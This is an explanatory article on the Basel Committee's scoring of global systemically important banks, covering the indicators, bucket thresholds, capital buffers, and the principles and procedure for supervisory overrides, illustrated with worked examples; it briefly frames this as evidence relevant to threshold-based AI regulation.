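# Supervisory judgment in the Basel scoring of global banks, and what its rare use suggests for AI thresholds

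## How the Basel Committee scores global banks

A global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, is a bank whose failure would seriously damage the world's financial system. International regulators have published a yearly list of these banks since 2011, and since 2012 they have sorted them into buckets, each with its own requirement for extra capital. The sorting follows a formula, although supervisors may depart from its result in exceptional cases. Some rules for artificial intelligence now also combine a numeric threshold with regulatory discretion, and the longer record of bank regulation is one of the few sources of evidence on how often regulators use such discretion.

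### Why some banks must hold extra capital

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners or from profits it has kept. Losses fall on capital before they reach depositors and other lenders, so a bank with more capital can survive larger losses. Supervisors set capital requirements as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe government bond.

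The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the chapter of the international banking standards that contains the formula, explains why the largest banks should face stricter requirements. A bank that pursues its own profit has little reason to consider the harm its collapse would do to others, so it may take risks that suit its shareholders but endanger everyone else. The problem is worse when lenders expect a government rescue, because they watch the bank less closely. The bank then takes more risk and gains an unfair advantage over competitors, and distress becomes more likely. Taxpayers may then have to pay for the rescue. Because the damage would cross borders, the Committee holds that the problem needs a minimum standard agreed worldwide.

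Besides holding extra capital, which is meant to make failure less likely, G-SIBs must meet other requirements meant to limit the harm if they do fail. The FSB (2025) lists a standard for total loss-absorbing capacity (capital together with debt that can take losses in a crisis), plans for an orderly winding-up, and stricter expectations about risk management.

The Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors and central banks, wrote the formula and runs it every year. It describes itself as the primary global standard setter for the prudential regulation of banks, meaning the rules that keep banks solvent. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) publishes the resulting list each November. The G20 countries created the FSB in 2009 in response to the financial crisis, according to Portfolio.hu's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), a Hungarian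 news report on the latest list. The FSB's members are central banks, finance ministries and supervisors of the main economies, along with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the Basel Committee.

The FSB cannot make binding law. Its members commit politically to carrying out its recommendations, and national authorities turn the list into requirements that banks must obey. The most important authority for any one bank is its home supervisor, in the country where the bank has its headquarters. Authorities in the other countries where it operates are its host supervisors.

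The percentages below are minimums, because national authorities may require more capital than the Basel standard does. The Federal Reserve sets the extra capital for American G-SIBs, and Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, counted six American banks whose domestic requirement exceeds the Basel figure.

### From a bank's accounts to its score

The formula compares each bank with a sample representing the global banking sector. The sample includes the world's 75 largest banks by total exposures, every bank that was a G-SIB the year before (unless supervisors agree on a compelling reason to leave it out), and any bank that national supervisors add at their discretion. Banks outside the sample with exposures above €200 billion must publish the same data, but their figures are not used in the calculation. A rule change would raise that threshold to €350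 billion and could spare 24 banks from reporting, according to Walker (2026), *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*.

Each bank in the sample reports 13 figures, called indicators, for its whole group, including subsidiaries. The indicators fall into five categories, each worth 20% of the score. The table gives the weights from the standard and the sample totals for the end of 2024. The totals come from *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, the web page where the Basel Committee publishes the data behind the scores.

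| Category (20% each) | Indicator | Weight | Sample total, end-2024 (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% | 112,282 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims across borders | 10% | 26,525 |
| | Liabilities across borders | 10% | 21,778 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system | 6.67% | 11,305 |
| | Liabilities within the financial system | 6.67% | 11,117 |
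| | Securities outstanding | 6.67% | 20,204 |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody | 6.67% | 227,864 |
| | Payments | 6.67% | 3,448,906 |
| | Underwriting of debt and shares | 3.33% | 9,105 |
| | Trading volume | 3.33% | 242,670 (fixed income); 250,876 (equities and other) |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives (face value) | 6.67% | 715,872 |
| | Level 3 assets | 6.67% | 756 |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 6.67% | 4,445 |

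Each category reflects a way a failing bank can hurt others. Other banks cannot quickly take over the business of a very large one, and its collapse shakes confidence in the rest. A bank with much business abroad is harder to wind up because authorities in many countries have to coordinate. Interconnectedness captures contagion, in which the failed bank's debts to other financial institutions become their losses. Substitutability concerns services such as payments or the safekeeping of securities, which customers may struggle to find elsewhere if a dominant provider disappears. Complexity makes a winding-up slower and more expensive, for instance when a bank holds Level 3 assets, which have no observable market price and whose value the bank has to estimate.

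The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is. The Basel Committee compares its approach to "loss given default", a lender's term for how much is lost if a borrower fails to pay. A cautious bank and a reckless one with the same 13 figures get the same score, so a supervisor who worries that a bank is badly run has to act on that worry with other tools.

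The arithmetic is simple. For each indicator, the bank's amount in euros is divided by the sample total and multiplied by 10,000, which gives the bank's share in basis points (hundredths of a percent). A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures thus scores 300 for size. The indicator scores within a category are averaged by weight, and the overall score is the plain average of the five category scores:

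```
indicator score = 10,000 × bank's amount / sample total
score = (size + cross-jurisdictional activity + interconnectedness
         + substitutability + complexity) / 5
```

The Committee capped the substitutability score at 500 because the category was affecting some banks' scores more than it had intended. The category can therefore add at most 100 points to the overall score. The last step is to round the overall score to the nearest whole basis point, with halves rounded up.

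The categories have equal weights, but a euro of Level 3 assets adds far more to a bank's score than a euro of total exposures. One point of overall score equals five points in the size category, or about €56 billion of exposures at the end of 2024. Level 3 assets are far scarcer. The whole sample held €756 billion of them, so one point on that indicator is about €76 million. Because the indicator makes up a fifteenth of the score, roughly €1.1 billion of extra Level 3 assets raises the overall score by one point. These figures are approximate, since a new asset usually counts under several indicators and also enlarges the sample total, but they suggest why complexity, the category that includes Level 3 assets, can move scores so much. The FSB named complexity as the largest contributor to score movements in the 2025 exercise.

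A French bank shows the whole calculation. European Union law calls a G-SIB a global systemically important institution (G-SII), and national authorities report their G-SIIs to the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board on a standard form. The French supervisor, the Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution (ACPR), published its form for the end-2024 data in December 2025. The ACPR's *Notification template for Article 131 of the Capital Requirements Directive (CRD)* gives these category scores for Groupe Crédit Agricole:

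| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Size | 232 |
| Substitutability | 150 |
| Complexity | 352 |
| Interconnectedness | 270 |
| Cross-border activity | 280 |
| Sum | 1,284 |
| Average | 256.8 |
| Overall score after rounding | 257 |

The size score of 232 means the group had 2.32% of the sample's exposures, or about €2.6 trillion. No category score is near the cap, so the overall score is the simple average of the category scores.

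Two other banks on the same form show how much the remaining categories matter. Société Générale and Groupe BPCE are almost equally large, with size scores of 145 and 140, yet their overall scores are 202 and 151. More than half of that difference comes from cross-border activity, where Société Générale scores 254 and BPCE 117. BPCE is on the list because of its complexity score of 309. Its other four categories average 112, which would be too low an overall score for a G-SIB.

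### Cut-off, buckets and capital buffers

A bank becomes a G-SIB under the formula when its score reaches the cut-off of 130 basis points. Above the cut-off, scores fall into buckets of 100 basis points, each with its own capital buffer. The buffer is extra capital that the bank must hold, set as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. It must be Common Equity Tier 1, the strongest form of capital, which is mainly ordinary shares and retained profits.

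| Bucket | Score | Capital buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% |

Crédit Agricole's score of 257 puts it in bucket 2, which carries a capital buffer of 1.5%. It would have to gain 73 points to reach bucket 3, or lose 28 to drop into bucket 1.

Bucket 5 is empty, and its steep buffer is meant to keep it that way by discouraging the largest banks from becoming more systemically important. If a bank's score exceeded the existing scale, the Committee would add another bucket of the same width with a higher buffer.

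Because the buffer moves in steps, a very small difference in score can have a large effect. A bank that scores 329 needs a buffer of 1.5%, and a bank that scores 330 needs 2.0%. If the bank has, for illustration, risk-weighted assets of €600 billion, that one point requires €3 billion of additional capital. The true gap can be even narrower because scores are rounded before banks are allocated to buckets, so 329.4 becomes 329 and 329.5 becomes 330. Within a bucket, a bank can gain up to 99 points without any change in its buffer. The steps are larger at the two ends of the scale, where a move from 129 to 130 takes a bank from no buffer to 1% and a move from 529 to 530 adds a full percentage point.

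A bank does not fully control which side of a boundary it lands on. Its score measures its importance relative to its peers, as a share of the sample's total, so the score rises when other banks in the sample shrink and falls when they grow. Between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024, the sample's total exposures increased from €66 trillion to €112 trillion. A bank that kept pace would have had the same size score at both dates, even though its exposures had grown by about 69%. The Committee has not changed the cut-off or the bucket boundaries since fixing them at the end of 2012.

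Exchange rates also affect scores. Banks convert their figures into euros at the 31 December rate, so a bank that keeps its books in dollars can gain points when the dollar strengthens, even if it does no new business. Correcting one bank's reporting error also affects other banks' scores, because it changes the total by which every bank's figures are divided. The Basel Committee reports that differences between the data that banks first disclose and the data it finally uses have typically been too small to move any bank to another bucket.

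### The yearly calendar

Most banks report their position as of 31 December. Canadian banks use 31 October, most Australian banks 30 September, and Indian and Japanese banks 31 March of the following year. Supervisors and the Committee review the data from June to August, and the Committee computes the scores in August.

On 2 October 2025, the Basel Committee (2025) approved the results based on end-2024 data for submission to the FSB. The FSB published its list in November, and on 27 November the Basel Committee (2025) released the accompanying sample totals and individual banks' indicators, which banks and outsiders can use to recompute the scores.

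Higher buffers take effect in January, about fourteen months after the list is published, which gives banks time to retain profits, issue shares or cut back their business. Those set by the November 2025 list apply from 1 January 2027, two years after the date of most of the balance sheets used to compile it. A lower buffer normally takes effect at once, though national authorities may postpone the reduction.

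The FSB published its 2026 list on 25 November 2026, with the same 29 banks as the year before. JPMorgan Chase is alone in bucket 4, five banks are in bucket 3, seven in bucket 2 and sixteen in bucket 1. Reuters reported that only two banks changed bucket (Gandel, 2026). BNP Paribas moved up from bucket 2 to 3, and the Japanese group MUFG moved down from bucket 2 to 1.

That list is still based on the method the Committee adopted in July 2018, which it is supposed to review every three years. On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) opened a consultation on the methodology and published final amendments to curb window dressing, the practice of trimming a balance sheet around the reporting date to get a lower score.

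## What can justify an override

Supervisory judgment is the power to depart from the formula's result, and an override is one use of it. The Basel Committee attached four principles to this power, in paragraph 40.23 of the standard:

1. Overrides are for exceptional cases, which the Committee expects to be rare.
2. Only the impact of a bank's failure counts, and its probability does not.
3. The quality of a country's arrangements for dealing with failed banks plays no role.
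4. The case must rest on well-documented and verifiable information, quantitative as well as qualitative.

### Exceptional cases only

Supervisory judgment exists for the banks that the indicators describe badly. In its consultation paper of July 2011, the Basel Committee acknowledged that global banks differ too widely in structure and activities for any measurement to rank all of them perfectly. In the cover note to the final rules, published that November, the Committee called the indicators proxies and described the measurement of systemic importance as being at an early stage.

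To meet the high bar for an override, a supervisor has to argue that the formula gets one particular bank seriously wrong, for a reason that does not apply to banks in general. Objections to the formula itself do not qualify. A supervisor may be right, for instance, that Level 3 assets weigh too heavily in the score, but that objection applies to every bank that holds such assets, so the remedy is to change the method. A score just short of a boundary is not exceptional either, since some banks will always be close to any boundary.

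The standard does not define "exceptional", either as a number of points or as a list of circumstances. The Committee also did not spell out why it wanted the bar so high, but its other aims suggest a reason. It wants the prospect of a lower buffer to encourage banks to become less systemically important. If supervisors often overrode the result, a bank that had cut its score could not count on the lower bucket, and the incentive would weaken. However, a predictable result also lets banks plan around the formula.

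### Impact, not probability

An override, like the score itself, must be based on the damage a bank's failure would do. A supervisor may argue that the failure would hurt others more, or less, than the score implies. For example, many smaller banks may depend on the bank for a service that no indicator records. Evidence about how likely the bank is to fail, such as reckless lending, poor management or thin capital, cannot justify an override, however strong it is. For the same reason, a bank cannot ask for a lower bucket because it is very safe.

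Many commenters on the 2011 proposals wanted measures more sensitive to risk, and a few suggested measuring size by risk-weighted assets. The Basel Committee refused because other parts of the Basel rules are meant to control a bank's risks.

The way the Committee worked out the size of the buffers provides a further reason. One benchmark in its analysis was a bank's expected impact:

```
expected impact = probability of failure × impact of failure
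```

The analysis estimated how much extra capital would bring the expected impact of a G-SIB's failure down to that of the largest banks outside the group. If a G-SIB's failure would do three times as much damage, it has to be a third as likely, and extra capital makes it less likely. The estimates ran from about 1% to 8% of risk-weighted assets, and the Committee chose buffers in the lower half of that range. On this logic, a bank's bucket has to reflect only the impact of its failure. A supervisor who moved a bank up because it looked fragile would also count the fragility twice, since risky assets already raise the ordinary capital requirement.

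Some facts bear on both the probability of a bank's failure and its impact. A bank that borrows heavily from professional lenders for short periods is more exposed to a run, and a run on it may also spread faster to other banks. Supervisors may cite only the faster spread to justify an override. Some of the Committee's own members combined the two in 2011, when they defended an indicator for this kind of funding by arguing that it captured both the bank's vulnerability to funding shocks and the risk to the wider system.

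### The country's resolution regime

Resolution is the process by which authorities wind up or restructure a failing bank while keeping its essential services running. Countries differ in how well their laws and agencies are prepared for it. Under the third principle, a home supervisor cannot cite an excellent national regime to seek a lower bucket, and a foreign supervisor cannot cite a poor one to seek a higher bucket. Supervisors can still cite facts about the bank itself, such as a structure so tangled that any authority would struggle to take it apart. This is a form of complexity, which the formula already treats as part of systemic importance.

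This exclusion is the least obvious of the four principles, because a good resolution regime should reduce the damage from a bank's failure, which is what the bucket measures. Many commenters made a similar argument in 2011 and asked the Basel Committee to lower the buffer for banks with credible recovery and resolution plans. The Committee discussed the idea at length but rejected it for the time being. The FSB had recommended in 2010 that countries combine better resolution with extra capital, so the Committee did not treat one as a replacement for the other. Countries were also still building their regimes, and the Committee expected the failure of a G-SIB to pose disproportionate risks in any case. It said that it could revisit the issue once there was verifiable progress, but the principle is still in the standard.

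A footnote to the principle allows national supervisors to act on the same concern by other means, such as imposing a higher surcharge on a G-SIB that lacks an effective and credible recovery and resolution plan. A bank can therefore face a higher capital requirement for poor preparation, even though good preparation cannot move it to a lower bucket.

### Documented and verifiable information

An override needs evidence that others can check, such as reported figures, contracts, records of payment flows or charts of a group's legal entities. A supervisor's general impression of a bank is not enough, even after years of close contact with it, probably because that supervisor does not make the decision alone. The Basel Committee wants the outcome to be consistent with its members' collective views, and most of them will never have examined the bank.

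Members of the public can check much less. According to the Basel Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026), the Committee's secretariat treats the raw data as confidential, and only a small working group sees them with the banks' names attached. Banks do not have to publish the additional figures that might support an override. An outsider who can recompute a bank's score may therefore be unable to test the case for overriding it, unless the bank or its supervisor publishes more.

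### Ancillary indicators

Those additional figures include the ancillary indicators, which banks report on the same form as the scored indicators. The ancillary indicators do not count toward the score, but supervisors may use them to support an override. The form for end-2025 data has ten, numbered 15.a to 15.k with no 15.c.

| Item | Ancillary indicator | What the bank reports |
|---|---|---|
| 15.a | Total liabilities | Everything it owes, leaving out its own capital and costs still due, such as taxes and wages |
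| 15.b | Retail funding | Deposits from retail customers and from small businesses with less than €1 million on deposit |
| 15.d | Total gross revenue | Interest income plus all other income |
| 15.e | Total net revenue | Gross revenue minus interest expense |
| 15.f | Foreign net revenue | Net revenue of branches and subsidiaries outside the home country |
| 15.g | Securities financing, provided | Cash and securities it hands over in repurchase agreements and securities loans |
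| 15.h | Securities financing, received | Cash and securities it receives in such deals |
| 15.i | Over-the-counter derivatives, positive value | Current value of contracts that are in its favour |
| 15.j | Over-the-counter derivatives, negative value | Current value of contracts that are against it |
| 15.k | Number of jurisdictions | Countries, including its own, where it has a branch, subsidiary or other consolidated entity |

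The Basel Committee explained most of these measures in 2011. Revenue gives a second view of size, which could matter for a bank that earns large fees on a modest balance sheet. The foreign share of revenue shows global reach. The securities financing and derivatives figures show how much key markets depend on the bank. The bank reports all four securities financing and derivatives items gross, without offsetting what it owes a trading partner against what the partner owes it. The derivatives items also use current market value, while the scored indicator uses face value. A contract with a face value of €100 million may currently be worth only €1 million to the party that is ahead.

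The number of jurisdictions in which a bank operates can reveal a problem that the score misses. Two banks that each have €400 billion of claims and €400 billion of liabilities abroad get the same score for cross-jurisdictional activity, because that category counts only amounts. If one does all its foreign business in two countries and the other is spread over 45, winding up the second would involve far more authorities, courts and local laws. The Committee gave this reason for the indicator in 2011 and added that it left aside any judgment on the quality of national regimes, which keeps the argument within the third principle.

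Total liabilities and retail funding are more useful together than apart. They allow a supervisor to estimate how much of a bank's funding comes from sources other than ordinary savers and small firms:

```
wholesale funding ratio = (total liabilities − retail funding) / total liabilities
```

Suppose that two banks each owe €600 billion. Retail funding is €450 billion at the first and €150 billion at the second, so their wholesale funding ratios are 25% and 75%. The scored indicators pick up part of this difference, because they include debts to financial institutions and securities outstanding. They do not single out large deposits from industrial companies in the home country, which are neither retail funding nor debts to the financial system. In its 2011 proposals, the Basel Committee included the wholesale funding ratio as a scored indicator, citing the financial crisis, when runs on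 banks that had financed illiquid assets with short-term debt spread quickly to other institutions and markets. Commenters objected that it looked like a new liquidity rule, and in 2013 the Committee replaced it with securities outstanding. A supervisor can still calculate the original ratio from total liabilities and retail funding, which are ancillary figures, but only approximately, because the current definition of retail funding leaves out bonds held by retail customers.

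None of these indicators has a weight or a threshold, so a presence in 45 countries can support an override only if a supervisor compares the bank with its peers and explains why the difference would matter in a failure. Total exposures and several other scored indicators include a group's insurance subsidiaries in full, while the ancillary indicators include them only as far as the ordinary capital rules do. A ratio that mixes the two could therefore mislead if the bank owns a large insurer.

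### Qualitative information

The Basel Committee allows supervisors to use qualitative information for relevant facts that do not fit into any indicator. Its only example is a major restructuring of a bank's operations, which might matter because the scores lag behind events. If a bank sold a large trading business in March 2025, the formula still counted that business in November because it used figures from the end of 2024.

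An override would not always help such a bank much. If the November 2025 list moved it up a bucket, the higher buffer would apply only from January 2027. By then the November 2026 list, which would use figures from after the sale, should have moved it down again, normally with immediate effect. An override would help more if the bank was already in the higher bucket, because it could move down about a year sooner.

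For a bank that grew through a takeover in March 2025, the delay would instead leave the buffer too low for the bank's size. The purchase would first count in the formula for the November 2026 list, and the higher buffer would apply from January 2028. An override in November 2025 would bring that forward to January 2027. A takeover is therefore probably the stronger case for using qualitative information.

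The Committee also requires supervisors to explain qualitative judgments thoroughly and support them with verifiable arguments. For the sale of a business, that would presumably mean the signed contract, the completion date and an estimate of how much the sale reduces each indicator. A chief executive's promise to simplify the group would be much weaker evidence, because nobody can verify a change that has not happened. The standard does not settle whether a firm plan could ever be enough. It is also slightly unclear whether qualitative information alone can justify an override. Paragraph 40.26 allows supervisors to base judgment on it, but the fourth principle calls for quantitative information as well, so a careful supervisor would bring both.

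### Changes in the wording since 2011

The four principles are almost the same today as in the consultation paper of July 2011. The Basel Committee made small edits in its standard of July 2013, such as replacing "given" with "of" in "the impact given the bank's distress/failure". When it revised the method in July 2018, it listed six changes, including a new indicator for trading volume and wider coverage of insurance subsidiaries, but none concerned supervisory judgment. The more interesting differences are in the text around the principles.

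| | July 2011 proposal | July 2013 standard | Current chapter, with the 2018 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancillary indicators | Listed in the document, with a reason for each | Listed in the reporting form and its instructions | As in 2013 |
| Overrides only in "exceptional, egregious cases" | Yes | Yes | "Exceptional cases" only |
| International peer review of judgment | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
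| What decides a G-SIB's bucket | Score | Score | Score and supervisory judgment |

Moving the list out of the standard made it easier to change. The 2011 list included stock market value as a rough guide to how a bank's failure would affect share markets, but the ten indicators on the latest form do not include it. The current instructions also define the indicators without giving the reasons that accompanied the original list.

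The word "egregious" suggested that a formula result had to be glaringly wrong before supervisors could override it. The current chapter omits the word, but its first principle still limits overrides to exceptional cases and says they should be rare. A law-firm article on Mondaq reports that the final rules of November 2011 included the peer review raised in the consultation. The current chapter has no provision under that name, although proposals still go through the Committee. The change to the sentence about buckets probably clarified an existing power, since even in 2011 the Committee's example of a worthwhile challenge was one that would change a bank's capital requirement.

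The Basel Committee's *Structure of the consolidated Basel Framework* (2024) lists four versions of chapter SCO40, effective from January 2019, January 2021, November 2021 and January 2027. In the November 2021 version, the principles for supervisory judgment are in paragraph 40.23, the ancillary indicators in 40.24 and 40.25, qualitative information in 40.26 and the procedure in 40.27 to 40.29. Their numbers and wording are the same in the January 2021 version. The 2027 version, the Basel Committee's *SCO40 Global systemically important banks* (2023), ends at 40.31, whereas the current disclosure rules run from 40.32 to 40.34. This suggests a cut at the end of the chapter, which would not change the numbers for supervisory judgment, but a citation for 2027 or later needs checking against the new text.

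### A bank at 125 points

A hypothetical bank shows how the principles work together. At the end of December it scores 125, five points below the cut-off. In March it buys a custody business from another bank in the sample and takes over the safekeeping of €3.4 trillion of securities, about 1.5% of the sample total at the end of 2024. If nothing else changes, the purchase adds about 50 points to the bank's substitutability score and 10 to its overall score.

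| Category | 31 December | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 90 | 90 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 150 | 150 |
| Interconnectedness | 110 | 110 |
| Substitutability | 95 | 145 |
| Complexity | 180 | 180 |
| Overall score | 125 | 135 |

The home supervisor proposes adding the bank to the list. It argues that many more investors would lose access to their securities if the bank failed, and that the purchase has raised the number of countries where the bank operates from 18 to 40. This argument is about impact and does not depend on the quality of any country's resolution regime. Other supervisors can check it against the contract, the custody records and the ancillary indicator for jurisdictions. The purchase is also a single large event that has made the year-end figures a poor description of this bank.

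The high bar is still the hardest requirement to meet. Other supervisors could reply that the formula will register the purchase next year without an override. The home supervisor's best answer is that waiting would delay the 1% buffer by a year, leaving a bank with a score of about 135 with no G-SIB buffer in the meantime. All four principles allow this argument, but they do not determine whether a year's delay is serious enough to justify an override.

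Now suppose there was no purchase. The supervisor proposes to add the bank because its property loans are going bad, its capital has fallen for three quarters in a row and its managers have ignored repeated warnings. The supervisor has inspection reports and audited figures for each point, and the bank may well need more capital. But the proposal breaks the second principle, because the evidence shows that the bank has become more likely to fail, not that its failure would do more damage than a score of 125 implies.

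## How an override is proposed and decided

No supervisor can override the formula alone. A home supervisor whose case satisfies all four principles still has to persuade the Basel Committee and then the FSB, and has only a month or two to do so. Foreign supervisors can also make proposals, under different conditions. Paragraphs 40.27 to 40.29 of the Basel Committee's standard set out the procedure, which has hardly changed since 2013.

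### From the data to the final decision

The procedure has five steps.

| Step | Who acts | What they do | How a proposal can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Banks and supervisors | Supply the data, with supervisory commentary, for every bank in the sample | The supervisor fails to gather the evidence it will need |
| 2 | Basel Committee | Computes the scores and allocates banks to buckets | The formula already gives the result the supervisor wanted |
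| 3 | Relevant authorities, mainly home and host supervisors | Propose adjustments to individual banks' scores | The proposal would change too little, or a foreign authority has not consulted |
| 4 | Basel Committee | Develops recommendations for the FSB | The Committee does not recommend the adjustment |
| 5 | FSB and national authorities, in consultation with the Committee | Make the final decisions | They do not adopt the recommendation |

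The last column is an inference from the division of roles, because the standard contains no voting rule and no list of grounds for rejection. The order of the steps favours the formula, because each bank is assigned a bucket based on its score before anyone proposes a change, and it stays there if no authority acts.

The supervisory commentary comes before the scores and covers every bank in the sample. The Committee does not define what the commentary should contain, but it gives supervisors an early chance to record facts that the indicators miss, such as a merger. A supervisor who described a merger in June will look more credible in September than one who first raises it after seeing an unwelcome score.

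Only authorities can propose an adjustment, so a bank that considers its bucket too high has to convince a supervisor to propose one. The standard refers to "an agreed process" for proposals but does not describe it beyond the conditions in the two paragraphs that follow.

Authorities have only one to two months to propose an override, consult each other and reach a common view, between the scoring in August and the Basel Committee's approval of the results around the start of October. In its 2013 standard, the Committee told banks to publish their indicators by the end of July, partly to leave time for supervisory judgment after the scoring. A supervisor who starts collecting evidence only after seeing the score will probably be too late.

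The fifth step is the vaguest, because the FSB and the national authorities decide together and the standard has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. The FSB cannot make binding law, so if it moved a bank to a higher bucket against the home authority's wishes, the published list could show a bucket that nobody in the bank's own country enforced. The Committee therefore has a practical reason to seek agreement before it sends a recommendation.

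The Committee wants supervisors to conduct the process "in an effective and transparent way", but it does not require anyone to publish a proposal or the reasons for rejecting one. A failed proposal may therefore leave no public trace, so published overrides are much weaker evidence of how often supervisors tried than of how often they succeeded.

### Materiality and consultation

Paragraph 40.28 sets two filters for challenges. The materiality filter, which applies to every authority, requires a challenge to make a material difference to the treatment of a specific bank. The Committee's example is a different capital buffer.

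This filter depends on the consequence of an error, not its size. Suppose a supervisor believes that a bank scores 235 but its failure would do as much damage as that of a typical bank scoring 320. The formula is then wrong by 85 points, but both scores belong to bucket 2 and the buffer stays at 1.5%, so the proposal fails. For a bank just below a boundary, an error of one point is material, though probably not exceptional. A proposal can succeed only if the error is serious and correcting it would move the bank to a different bucket.

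The consultation filter applies only to an authority that is not the bank's home supervisor. It must take into account the views of the home supervisor and the major host supervisors, such as the members of the bank's supervisory college, the standing group through which national authorities jointly oversee an international bank. The Committee's stated aim is to avoid wasting resources. A host supervisor may know the local subsidiary well but the rest of the group only slightly, and a conversation with the home supervisor could reveal an innocent explanation for an apparent gap in the score.

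The host supervisor must take the home supervisor's view into account, but at this stage it can send its proposal to the Committee even if the home supervisor objects. The paragraph does not require a home supervisor to consult the hosts before proposing a change for its own bank.

### Unequal burdens of proof

In paragraph 40.29, the Committee makes the strength of the required evidence depend on who proposes the change and in which direction.

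| | Lower capital requirement | Higher capital requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **Home supervisor** | Closer scrutiny and a stronger justification | Ordinary burden |
| **Any other authority** | Ordinary burden | Higher standards of proof and documentation |

All overrides must meet the four principles, so even the ordinary burden of proof is heavy. The Committee has not specified how much more evidence the heavier burden requires.

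The Basel Committee says it treats proposals to lower a bank's requirement differently from proposals to raise it because it sets minimum standards. This reason works well for proposals from home supervisors. If a home supervisor could easily lower the requirement for its own bank, the international minimum would mean little. A home supervisor's proposal to raise the requirement doesn't threaten the minimum, and blocking it would achieve little, because countries are free to demand more than the standard requires.

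The reason is much less convincing for other authorities. If the Committee is concerned about the minimum, it should be wary of every proposal to lower a requirement, whoever makes it. Yet a foreign authority faces only the ordinary burden of proof when it wants a lower requirement, and a heavier one when it wants a higher requirement, even though a higher requirement could not weaken the minimum. The fact that the standards are minimums can explain why the direction of a proposal matters but not, without some further premise, why the burden reverses when the proposer changes.

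One possible premise is that the home country decides everything beyond the minimum. On this view, a foreign authority that asks for a higher bucket is asking the Committee to take away part of that choice, and it should have to justify the request. The foreign authority also has another remedy, because paragraph 40.5 lets the country that hosts a subsidiary apply the extra capital requirement to that subsidiary as well as to the group.

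But this defence holds only if the formula sets the right minimum, which the foreign authority disputes. If a score understates the damage a bank would do abroad, the home country has little reason to correct it, because other countries would suffer most of the damage. The Committee cited this kind of harm to justify a worldwide minimum. Extra capital in a local subsidiary is also only a partial remedy, since it does not make the parent bank safer or protect customers who deal with the group through a branch.

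Self-interest explains all four combinations better than the Committee's own explanation, although the Committee does not offer it. A home supervisor may want to spare its own bank, while a foreign authority may want to burden a competitor of its own banks or gain protection at another country's expense. The rule requires extra proof from each when its proposal would serve its expected interest. A proposal against that interest is more credible from the start.

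### A host supervisor's proposal

An imaginary case shows how much a host supervisor has to do. A bank based in one country has a large subsidiary in another. The subsidiary makes international payments for 70 small banks in nine countries, and most of these banks have no other bank to do this for them. The payments total €2 trillion a year, but using the sample total for the end of 2024, they add only about 0.4 points to the group's overall score, because the payments indicator measures the value of payments, not whether customers have an alternative.

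In June, the host supervisor describes the payment service in the supervisory commentary. In August, the Committee computes the group's score:

| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Size | 300 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 390 |
| Interconnectedness | 310 |
| Substitutability | 270 |
| Complexity | 320 |
| Overall score | 318 |

The bank's score puts it in bucket 2, but the host supervisor thinks it should be in bucket 3, which begins 12 points above that score. The proposal is material because it would raise the bank's capital buffer from 1.5% to 2.0% of risk-weighted assets. If the bank has risk-weighted assets of €700 billion, it would need another €3.5 billion of capital.

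To gain the twelve points through the payments indicator alone, the bank would need about €62 trillion of additional payments a year, roughly 30 times what it handles for the 70 small banks. That is too much to attribute to volume the formula missed. The host supervisor therefore has to argue that losing the service would do far more damage than one would expect from its volume, because trade payments in nine countries would stop and the disruption would spread to their trading partners.

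Early in September, the host supervisor consults the college. The home supervisor objects that two other international banks already operate in most of the nine countries and could take over the payments within weeks. Another major host supervisor supports the proposal. The proposing authority had also planned to argue that the home country has weak laws for winding up banks, but it drops this point because the third principle excludes it. It then goes ahead with the proposal despite the home supervisor's objection.

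The host supervisor submits payment records, the contracts with the small banks and a survey in which 40 of the 70 banks report that they could not find a replacement within three months. The home supervisor replies with the two competitors' own estimates of how fast they could open accounts. Other Committee members may find the survey somewhat more persuasive and still reject the proposal, because a foreign authority that wants a higher requirement bears a heavier burden of proof, which a slight advantage in the evidence does not meet. If the home supervisor had submitted the same evidence for the same proposal, it would have faced only the ordinary burden and would not have had to consult first.

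If the Committee rejects the proposal at the start of October, the November list shows the bank in bucket 2, and outsiders may never learn of the dispute. If the Committee recommends the change and the FSB and national authorities accept it, the list shows the bank in bucket 3, and the higher buffer applies from the January fourteen months later. The home country has to impose that buffer under its own law.

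### The power in European Union law

Article 131(10) of the Capital Requirements Directive, the European Union's main law on bank supervision, lets national authorities exercise supervisory judgment in three ways. They may move a G-SIB to a higher bucket, designate a bank as a G-SIB when its score is below the cut-off, or, on narrower grounds, move a G-SIB to a lower bucket. They may place a newly designated bank directly into a bucket above bucket 1.

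The directive's original 2013 text, in the title on *Prudential Supervision*, had only the two powers that make requirements stricter. A 2019 amendment added the power to move a bank to a lower bucket, which the French supervisor later used for BNP Paribas. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 1222/2014* (2014), as amended up to March 2021, contains the tests and deadlines. National authorities calculate the scores by 1 September and then must send written reasons for any override to the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank rules across the EU.

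| Power | What the authority has to assess | Reasons due | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a bank's bucket, point (a) | Whether its failure would have a higher negative impact on global markets and the world economy | 1 November | 1 January of the second year after the exercise |
| Designate a bank below the cut-off, point (b) | Whether its failure would have a significant negative impact on them | 1 November | 1 January of the second year after the exercise |
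| Lower a bank's bucket, point (c) | Whether its failure would have a lower negative impact on them, on the basis of the alternative score | 30 September | 1 January of the next year, unless the authority delays it |

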